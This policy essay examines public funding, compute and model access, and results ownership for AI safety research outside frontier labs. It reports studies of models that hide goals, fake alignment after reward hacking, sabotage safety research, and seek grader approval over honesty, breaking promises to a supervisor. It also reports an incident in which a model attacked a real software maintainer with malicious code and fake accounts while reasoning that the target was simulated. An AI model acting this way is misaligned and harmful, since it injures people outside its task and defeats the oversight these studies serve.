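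Frontier labs may neglect three kinds of safety research, each for a different reason. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model to study it may alarm the public, encourage new regulation, and look negligent in court if one of its products later behaves the same way. When systems from several companies interact badly, blame is hard to assign, so no single company has much reason to prevent these failures. Safety by design could mean replacing deep learning, the method behind all the labs' successful products, with something that may take many years to work.

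The count misses some research, and its categories are broad. Delaney and colleagues could not see unpublished work, and they had to correct their first version because faulty code had left out relevant papers. Their search also missed some of Google DeepMind's work on how AI systems cooperate, partly because the titles lacked the right search terms. The "human feedback" category includes the standard method of training a chatbot on people's ratings, which is useful in products right away. It also includes debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and which is still far from any product. A grant for research on debate could add a good deal even though debate falls into the most crowded category in the table.

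### Which forecasts failed

The forecast about model organisms proved wrong within a year. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had four teams try to discover it. Three succeeded. Later that year, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model ways of cheating on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model went on to do worse things, such as pretending to be aligned and sabotaging safety research.

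Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might continue this kind of work against its own interests, because its researchers had started it. But OpenAI took it up as well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained models on bad answers in narrow subjects, found that the models became malicious in general, and traced the change to particular patterns inside them. The labs may have done this research because they needed to understand misbehaviour that had begun to appear in their own products.

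The forecast about multi-agent safety has held up better. Google DeepMind has published on the subject, including *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), in which Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose controlled markets where AI agents can trade under supervision. But the paper does not test this proposal, and they think researchers have given groups of agents far less attention than single systems.

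The labs still do little work on safety by design. The closest example is probably *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), in which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, several of them at Google, build a protective layer around an ordinary language model. The layer can guarantee that certain attacks fail, but it does not make the model itself safer. However, public money already supports research on safety by design. ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which funds work on mathematical guarantees that an AI system is safe. That is more than twice the budget of the Alignment Project. Another grant on this topic would add to what the labs do, but it might duplicate other public spending.

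The labs have also moved into some of the areas where Delaney and colleagues expected growth. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for misaligned behaviour in its models' activity, and OpenAI had published nine reports on misalignment by September 2026.

A few papers can show that a topic is no longer neglected, but only a new count would show how much attention it gets. Still, the failure on model organisms is awkward for funders, because a list of neglected topics can go out of date before they pay the first grant. When the Alignment Project opened for applications in July 2025 with model organisms among its priorities, two of the three labs had already published on them.

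### What happens after release

There is a different gap in research on AI products in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. Companies did not neglect safety in general. After an adjustment for the number of authors from each institution, 16 percent of the companies' papers dealt with it, compared with 12 percent of the universities'.

 

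The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight risky areas, among them medicine, finance, misinformation and AI's effect on people's behaviour. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' papers matched. On misinformation, they found 8 papers from companies and 53 from universities. On behaviour, which covers persuasion and flattery, they found 6 from companies and 16 from universities. None of these dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

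The percentages are low partly because most papers on generative AI have nothing to do with safety, and because a word search misses papers that use other terms. But companies have an obvious reason to avoid research that could end up as evidence in a lawsuit against them, so public money spent on such research is likely to largely fund work that would not otherwise be done. AISI's experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive are an example of this kind of research.

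Universities have no such reason to stay away, yet they hardly do better. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. If they are right, grants alone would not produce much research. They also found signs that companies published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, perhaps for competitive reasons. A drop in publishing would make paper counts a less reliable guide for funders to the research the labs are doing.

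### The Alignment Project's record

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply until 10 September. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

AISI allowed one week to screen the applications. The 101 shortlisted teams then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from an expert AISI assigned to them. A panel that did not include these experts assessed the revised proposals, and each funder could also score them by its own criteria. Sixty projects won grants, fewer than one in thirteen of the applications.

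AISI announced the winners and £12 million of new money, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and three private funders had joined since the launch, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. AISI also said the next round would open in summer 2026, a plan it has since all but dropped. More than 700 unsuccessful applicants therefore lost the chance to try again this year.

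Research funded by the Alignment Project has begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) credits grants from the project and from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Midtraining is a stage between a model's first training on huge amounts of text and its later fine-tuning, and some researchers use it to teach the model how it should behave. In March 2026, OpenAI had published its own study of how far the method generalises, so the Alignment Project's grant helped pay for outsiders to test a method that a lab was already testing. Because Coefficient Giving also funded the paper, it is hard to say how much of the work depended on the Alignment Project.

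### Which grants cover topics the labs leave alone?

When introducing its list of research areas, UK AISI said it chose ones that "the AI safety community currently underrates". That community includes many people outside the labs, so a topic it underrates is not necessarily one that the labs neglect. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI also suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists of problems from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

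Eight of the sixty grants show how much the overlap varies. AISI chose three of them to illustrate the range, and the winners' institutions announced the other five.

| Team | Subject of the grant | Nearest topic in the 2022–24 count | Likely overlap with the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI system that is safe by design | Safety by design (2 papers) | Low |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Rules and incentives around AI systems | Multi-agent safety (0) | Low |
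| Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training produces a dangerous system | Power-seeking (3) | Low |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | A training method with more predictable results | None | Medium |
| Jiang | Statistics of rare failures | Robustness (10) | Medium |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Models that notice when someone is testing them | Safety evaluations (9) | High |
| Kong | Correcting misalignment that emerges during training | Model organisms (1) | High |
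| Duchi, Johari and Van Roy | Data that reflects people's honest preferences | Human feedback (31) | High |

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The labs have little commercial reason to build such a system. But LawZero was already working on it before the grant, which may only have enlarged or sped up the project.

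The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information shape behaviour. With colleagues, they are applying this work to AI, including what a system should remember and forget. Ben Van Roy's project at Stanford aims to develop a general theory of misalignment, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Both projects are theoretical and unlikely to improve a product soon, so they are probably the clearest cases of additionality among the eight.

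Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Their version follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. Labs care a great deal about optimisers because better ones save money. They will want this one anyway if it trains models faster, but may not bother with it if it only makes training more predictable.

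The case for the other grants depends less on the topic, because public money may change how researchers approach a problem, or who can use the results, even if it does not add a new topic. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, has five researchers working full-time for two years on test awareness, which labs also study because it spoils their own tests. The institute plans to release its measurement tools, data and recipes for model organisms as open source. In Canada, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, fellows at the Alberta research institute Amii, each receive $165,000 for the first year (Amii, 2026). Jiang is borrowing statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events.

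### One accident, two investigations

In 2026, AISI and Anthropic both studied the same accident, which makes it easier to see what public research adds. AISI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Some of the models had acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

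Anthropic took an interest in AISI's incident without needing public money. It had already studied four similar incidents in its own tests and used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for others. It then investigated AISI's incident, and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings.

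Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. An AI agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of events with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

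After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument for this claim, all of which favoured carrying on with the task. In 12 percent of its answers, for example, the model treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards models for reaching convenient conclusions.

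On much of this, the public study mainly confirmed what a lab had already published. Anthropic had found the same bias in its own incidents, and had warned that one of its monitors would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions look harmless. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a model could behave well in conversation but badly as an agent.

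To compare companies, the researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Company | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
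| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

AISI had the full written reasoning of all eight models and ran the models without their cyber safeguards. Rival companies are unlikely to give each other that kind of access, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could easily have produced this table alone.

Järviniemi and colleagues also interpret the table cautiously. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but the researchers do not credit the drop to better alignment, though a company might be tempted to present it as a success. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs. The zero for GPT-5.5 is not very reassuring either, because that model held back mostly when it ran into practical obstacles, and less often because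 it judged the attack to be wrong. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

Delaney and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments should pay for safety evaluations even though labs do many of their own, because a company has a reason to design tests that its models will pass. The AISI study supports this argument, but it also shows that government and company research depend on each other. AISI built its exercises with Petri, a free testing tool from Anthropic, and could not check its main explanation because it lacked information about how the companies train their models.

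AISI had a stake in how the incident was explained, because its own test had gone wrong. An explanation that focuses on the model's faults is convenient for the people who connected the model to the internet. The institute did admit that its "evaluation design choices" had partly enabled the incident, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. AISI is sharing the transcripts with the non-profit METR for an independent review.

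The study is better evidence for a public institute than for a pooled fund, because its main contribution came from AISI's access to competing companies' models. A university team with a £450,000 grant would not normally have that access.

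## Can outsiders do it without the labs' chips and models?

Outside researchers can lack computing power or access to the models. A government can rent chips for them from cloud companies, but it cannot buy the weights of the best closed models, because the labs do not sell them. Making labs spend a larger share of their compute on safety would not give outsiders access to the models either.

Some safety research needs little access to the labs' chips or models. Bergemann and Morris can do much of their work on rules and incentives with mathematics alone. But Jiang's work on rare failures probably requires running a model a great many times, and the ELLIS Institute's work on test awareness requires access to a model's internals.

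### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access into three levels. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box access also lets researchers see some of the model's internal states and fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose. White-box access gives them the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, source code and logs. Researchers also learn different things from versions of a model saved during training and from records of how the lab uses it, so the table lists these separately.

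| Access | What a researcher can do | A question it makes answerable | Possible with open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the answers | Will the model help with a cyberattack if someone asks? | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data | How dangerous is the model once someone trains away its refusals? | Yes |
| Weights | Read and change the model's internal workings | Does the model think about its grader without mentioning it? | Yes |
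| Versions saved during training | Compare the model at several stages | Did training cause a bad habit, and when? | Rarely |
| Records of internal use | See what the model did in the lab's own work | How often does it break rules on real jobs? | No |

Any paying customer can query a model, but a released product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits can leave researchers with too few results to support a conclusion. If a model misbehaves on average once in every 1,000 runs, a researcher needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Queries are also unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

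Querying a model is much more useful when the lab lifts its usual restrictions, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for the hacking exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran. Ordinary customers usually get neither a model's full written reasoning nor a version without safeguards.

Fine-tuning helps show the most a model can do. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to, and further training can bring out that ability. Some labs let customers fine-tune their models but may filter the training data, which can block the experiments a safety researcher most wants to run.

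Researchers who have a model's weights can find things that never appear in its written output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from Anthropic. The company monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of the episodes it sampled, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represents the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the pattern was affecting its behavior.

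Records of internal use are probably the hardest to get. Anthropic could search its own transcripts for incidents like the one at AISI, while AISI lacked even the training details it needed to check its explanation. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside access to training data, source code and internal test results as "currently highly limited", and developers decide whether to grant any access at all.

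### A study that needed o3's training history

In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study that no outsider could have done alone. Højmark and colleagues asked whether a model does what its users and developers want or whatever it expects to score well. The question arises because labs train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model that aims to do the job behaves the same as one that aims only for a high score. The researchers call pursuing the grader's approval "reward-seeking".

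To separate the two motives, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader. They had an AI write thousands of fake memos, style guides and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's grader preferred one way of writing a piece of code and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. In a matching set, the preferences were swapped. They trained one copy of the model on each set, using about 20 million tokens (word fragments) per copy, then gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each style appeared.

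Suppose one copy has learned that the grader favors list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and uses them in 70 percent of its programs. The other copy has learned that the grader favors ordinary loops, and uses comprehensions in only 20 percent. The gap of 50 percentage points measures how much the grader's preferences affect the model's choices. The researchers convert each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), before they subtract. Here the result is 0.85 − (−1.39), or about 2.2. The conversion matters when a rate is close to 0 or 100 percent and has little room to move, even if the grader's preferences affect the model strongly.

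The documents had to set two preferences against each other because, in early trials where the researchers changed only one, models guessed that everyone else shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leaders would endorse the law, and used comprehensions.

The main experiment compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Each version of the model needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions. The researchers used four versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

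On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the job without it. These are the rates at which two versions of o3 broke the promise:

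| Version of o3 | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Whether the late version was honest depended largely on what it predicted would score well. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar result. The study doesn't show that OpenAI's released o3 behaved this way, because the versions tested had no safety training. It also covers only one training run and mostly programming tasks. But it is strong evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can push a model towards seeking high scores from its grader. Without studies like this, a lab would struggle to notice, because such a model also does well on safety tests.

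The main obstacle for outsiders was probably access to unreleased models, not computing power. The 144 fine-tuned copies for the style experiment took under 3 billion tokens of training text, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion. Fine-tuning a very large model still takes a large group of chips, though for a short time. The style tests took about 600,000 runs, which at 10 cents each would cost $60,000, about a tenth of an average Alignment Project grant. But a grant could not buy the four unreleased versions of o3, and OpenAI's staff did most of the training on them.

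### How far open-weight models can fill the gap

Researchers can query open-weight models, fine-tune them and study their weights without anyone's permission. These models are also closer to closed models than many people assume. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

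The lag seems longer in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of cyber ability from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. This lag is slightly longer than the one UK AISI found for older open models, but the two groups used different tests and the closed models had also improved. All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Labs also have stronger unreleased models, so open models are further behind the real frontier.

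For most research on how models go wrong, a lag of three to seven months does not matter much. Højmark and colleagues ran part of their study on open-weight models, so it is possible to see what carries over to them. To test their method, they trained three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right target in most cases. For the copy trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think they trained that copy too weakly, which is plausible, since gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. They trained the copies through Tinker, a commercial service that fine-tunes models on its own chips, so a university with a modest budget could do the same.

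They then tested models that the non-profit Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the Kimi series.

A university could use open models to discover that a certain kind of training tends to produce a certain kind of misbehaviour, and to develop a way to detect it. But it could not tell from those results how often the newest Claude or GPT misbehaves. In AISI's hacking exercises, the rate of attempts ranged from 0 to 60 percent among Anthropic's models alone.

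Open weights also leave out the training history, though a few non-commercial developers publish it. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, for example, has released its OLMo models with their training data and many versions saved during training. Outsiders can use these to study how a behavior develops. But the OLMo models are much weaker than the labs' best, and the labs keep their training recipes secret, so nobody can be sure that a result from OLMo would hold for a model trained at OpenAI.

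### Public computing power

Governments either let researchers apply for time on public machines or give them credits to spend on commercial ones. The US National Science Foundation's National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, does both. Researchers at American institutions submit proposals, and successful teams get time on federal supercomputers or credits donated by companies, including some for OpenAI and Anthropic models.

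Britain's equivalent, the AI Research Resource, relies heavily on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. If the 60 Alignment Project teams had the whole machine to themselves, each would have about 90 chips, plenty to fine-tune an open-weight model but far too few to train a frontier one. In practice, they would have to share the machine with researchers from other fields.

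The EU offers start-ups and researchers time at its AI Factories, centres built around the EuroHPC supercomputers, and plans much larger gigafactories. The news site EUbusiness reports that the Commission has set aside €600 million from Horizon Europe to buy dedicated time at the gigafactories for RAISE, the planned European body for AI in science. EuroHPC is supposed to ensure that EU-funded projects get priority. The sum is large by the standards of public research, but less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in two weeks of the second quarter of 2026. Safety researchers would also have to compete for the time with people working on cancer treatments and earthquake prediction.

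When the Alignment Project launched, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised it up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). This is probably the total for the whole fund, since the fund had only a little over £15 million at the time. Divided among 60 projects, the credits come to at most about £83,000 each.

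Funding delays are also a problem. The first Alignment Project teams were due to start work nearly four months after applications closed, and Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by less than that. If a team designs its experiments around one model, a better one may be free to download by the time its money arrives. Any scheme that reviews proposals in rounds has this problem, which is a good reason to let teams change models without asking permission.

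### What £1 million buys

Researchers at the labs now do much of their work through AI agents, and working the same way is expensive for outsiders. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. The Alignment Project's largest grant, £1 million (about $1.34 million), would cover about 560 days of one researcher's use at that rate, leaving nothing for salaries or for chips to train models on.

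One researcher working 220 days a year would use up the grant in about two and a half years, and a team of five would use it up in about six months. The ELLIS Institute has five people working on test awareness for two years, and giving each of them the same daily budget would cost about $5.3 million (£3.9 million). An average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 would cover one person's daily budget for a little over a year.

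The calculation exaggerates the problem in some ways. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, so its real cost is lower. Much safety research, especially theory, needs far fewer agents than building a frontier model. Cheaper models can also do part of the work. According to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI newsletter, 2026), Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. At a tenth of the price, £1 million would last about 5,600 researcher-days, though the team would have to repair more failures.

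Still, the gap in working speed between labs and outsiders is probably growing. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. A team that cannot pay for agents has to do those tasks by hand.

Labs can narrow this gap cheaply by donating credits, as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to do for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Credits probably cost a lab much less than their face value, because list prices usually include a profit margin. But credits for a closed model mostly buy queries, so even a large donation would not have made the o3 study possible.

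### Testing agreements

Deeper access to closed models comes through agreements between labs and public institutes. The American institute, CAISI, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

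These agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the companies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, and CAISI can test in classified settings. CAISI's access is excellent, but outsiders have lately learned little from it. CAISI, whose new name includes "Super Intelligence", has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also has no permanent director.

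The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. A month later it had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so researchers outside government could not see what the companies had agreed to.

Britain's AISI has worked with Google DeepMind since about 2023. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, from December 2025, the company promises AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. Google DeepMind (2025) also offered to share data and ideas and to publish joint reports. One of the first joint topics is how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misalignment, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. This work is hard to do with ordinary queries. But the memorandum is not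 legally binding, according to Computer Weekly's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to deliver AI*, so AISI could not enforce it in court.

AISI's access to new models can disappear quickly, as it learned in September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time the company had left it out of such tests. Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official's explanation: "Because they're American companies".

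The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's study of 23 October included results for Mythos 5.1, so the harm to its research was fairly small. But AISI's job is to find dangers before models are released, and a few weeks can be all the time it has to do that.

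A binding contract with Anthropic might not have helped, because the pressure came from the company's own government. Stan also reports that earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar order could cut off Alignment Project teams in Britain, Canada and Germany, whatever their grants allow them to buy. The teams could keep working on open-weight models they had already downloaded.

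Even when labs supply a model, they can limit research by withholding its full reasoning, refusing to lift safeguards, or retiring an old version so that nobody can repeat an experiment on it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities cannot compete with companies at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and keeping it reproducible. That advice is sensible with regard to computing power, but it is harder to follow for closed models, because checking a lab's findings often takes more access than ordinary users have.

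Labs have good reasons to withhold model weights. Anyone who steals them can strip out the model's safeguards, and every extra copy in a university makes theft easier. The o3 study avoided this problem because OpenAI's staff ran most of the training themselves, but outsiders who work this way depend on the lab for staff time as well as permission.

The EU has a legal alternative. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Researchers from a Network of Excellence could in principle be among those experts. But the Commission may use this power only to check a company's compliance with the Act or to investigate serious risks, so researchers would have no right to run a study like the one on o3 just because they wanted to know the answer.

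## Who owns the results and who may publish them

When outside researchers do get to study a lab's model, a contract determines who may use their findings, and therefore to what extent the work becomes a public good.

### A company's model and a university's test

Suppose a company joins a network and brings a model it has never released. A university team in the network uses the model to build a test that detects when an AI system deliberately performs badly. The model is the company's background, which means something a member owned before the project started. The test, including its questions and code, and the model's scores are results, which means things the project produced. An access right lets one member use another's background or results, free or for a fee. The university needs access rights to work on the model, and the company will need them to run the university's test on its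 next model.

The university also wants to publish the test, try it on other companies' models, and perhaps license it to a start-up that audits AI systems. The company may worry that the paper will reveal how its model works or make bad scores public. If its engineers wrote half the code, it may think it owns half the test. Members will find it hard to settle such disputes fairly once they have seen the scores, so they need to agree on the rules before they start.

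### Horizon Europe

The EU sets its rules in a model grant agreement, the standard contract for Horizon Europe projects. Whoever produces a result owns it, so the university owns the test. If the company's engineers helped and nobody can separate the contributions, the university and the company own it jointly. Each can grant outsiders non-exclusive licences if it notifies the other owner and pays it fair compensation.

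While the project runs, partners give each other free access to the background they need for their tasks. But they agree beforehand on what counts as background and can restrict access to it. A company can use that agreement to keep its model weights off a university's computers, and most labs probably would.

After the project, a partner can ask for access to another partner's results if it needs them to use its own. The terms must be fair and reasonable, which can mean free, and the partner normally has to ask within a year of the project's end. The company could probably get the test this way. A rival lab outside the consortium has no such right and has to wait for the university to publish the test or offer a licence. EU institutions can use the results free of charge for policy work, so the AI Office could use the test for that purpose.

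Partners have to make their results public as soon as they reasonably can, and their peer-reviewed papers must be free to read from the day of publication. The agreement makes exceptions for intellectual property, security and partners' legitimate interests. A partner that plans to publish normally gives the others 15 days' notice. Another partner can object if it can show that publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests, and the authors have to deal with the objection before they publish. The company could use this clause to protect a trade secret, but because "legitimate interests" is a broad phrase, it could also try to use the clause against a paper that merely makes its model look bad.

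The EU can also block some sales of results. In its call for a €17 million pilot of RAISE, which is to link leading AI laboratories in a virtual institute, a partner must notify the funder before selling a result or licensing it exclusively. The funder can object for up to four years after the project ends. *Apply AI*, from Ideal-ist, a network of advisers on EU digital research funding, reproduces these conditions. Under this rule, the university could not sell its test to a single lab without telling the funder. However, the EU adds the condition only to some calls, and it does not stop the university from withholding the test.

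Much therefore depends on the consortium agreement, which the partners negotiate among themselves and rarely publish.

### The NIST consortium

Under the 2023 contract for the NIST consortium, inventions go into the public domain, so nobody could patent the university's test and any lab could use it for free. This does more to spread results than the EU's rules do.

The contract gives members much weaker rights to what the others contribute. No member has to share its secrets, so the company could join the consortium without giving the university access to its model. The university might then have to build its test on an open-weight model and hope the test also works on the company's.

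A member would also lose control over when it publishes. Members may not publish before NIST publishes the collective results, and their papers go through a 30-day review so that trade secrets can be removed. The review period is reasonable, but the wait for NIST is more worrying because it has no obvious end. A member could wait a long time for reasons unrelated to its paper, especially now that CAISI has stopped publishing its own research.

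The 2026 amendment restricts what members may say about the consortium itself. Using a set text from NIST, a member may state that it is collaborating with NIST on a new science of measurement for AI, that NIST does not evaluate or endorse products through the consortium, and where to find the official notices. Members should make no other public statements about the consortium. They may repost news about it only if the news comes from NIST, and they must send op-eds and similar pieces to NIST for clearance. NIST warns that it will "take appropriate action" against members who go beyond the set text.

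NIST has a good reason for some of these limits, since a company could otherwise advertise its membership as government approval. But a ban on claiming endorsement would have been enough to prevent that. As written, the rule also covers a university that wants to warn people because it thinks a task group has ignored a serious danger. Members might well want to comment, since NIST has just changed the consortium's purpose. The limits apply to statements about the consortium, so members should still be free to publish research they do outside it.

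### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) set no rules on ownership or publication in its public call for the Alignment Project. Those terms are in the funding agreement that each team signs before it starts. British government grants usually leave intellectual property with the recipient and give the funding department a free licence to use it. If the Alignment Project follows that practice, the university in the example would own its test, and AISI could run it on any model it examines.

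The call's one warning for companies is that for-profit applicants face additional terms "according to the requirements of our coalition of funding partners", which include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Since some of the partners are investors, a start-up could take public money, accept conditions from a coalition that includes a frontier lab, and then sell shares to one of its members. That may be sensible, since a start-up that goes bankrupt won't spread safety knowledge. But unless AISI publishes the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether a funder gets early or exclusive use of the work.

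So far, grant holders seem to be working openly. The ELLIS Institute plans to release its tools and data as open source, and the midtraining study is public. But these researchers had strong reasons to publish anyway, so both examples are weak evidence of what the agreements require. A better test would be whether a start-up with a product to protect publishes its results, or whether a paper that criticises one of the funders is published.

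### Two consortia in drug research

Drug companies also compete fiercely and need some of the same basic knowledge, and they have tried both ways of sharing it.

The Structural Genomics Consortium began in the early 2000s with money from the Wellcome Trust, Canadian public funders and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Its scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of human proteins, which drug designers need to know, and put them in a public database. They do not patent this work, and the companies that pay for it get no early access. Funding companies can propose proteins for the list of targets, which is confidential, so their rivals do not learn which diseases they are working on.

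Companies accept these terms because they make money from drugs, and a protein's shape is only a starting point. Each company can still patent a drug it designs using that shape. Tests for AI systems are similar, because labs sell models and a lab loses little if a rival uses the same test.

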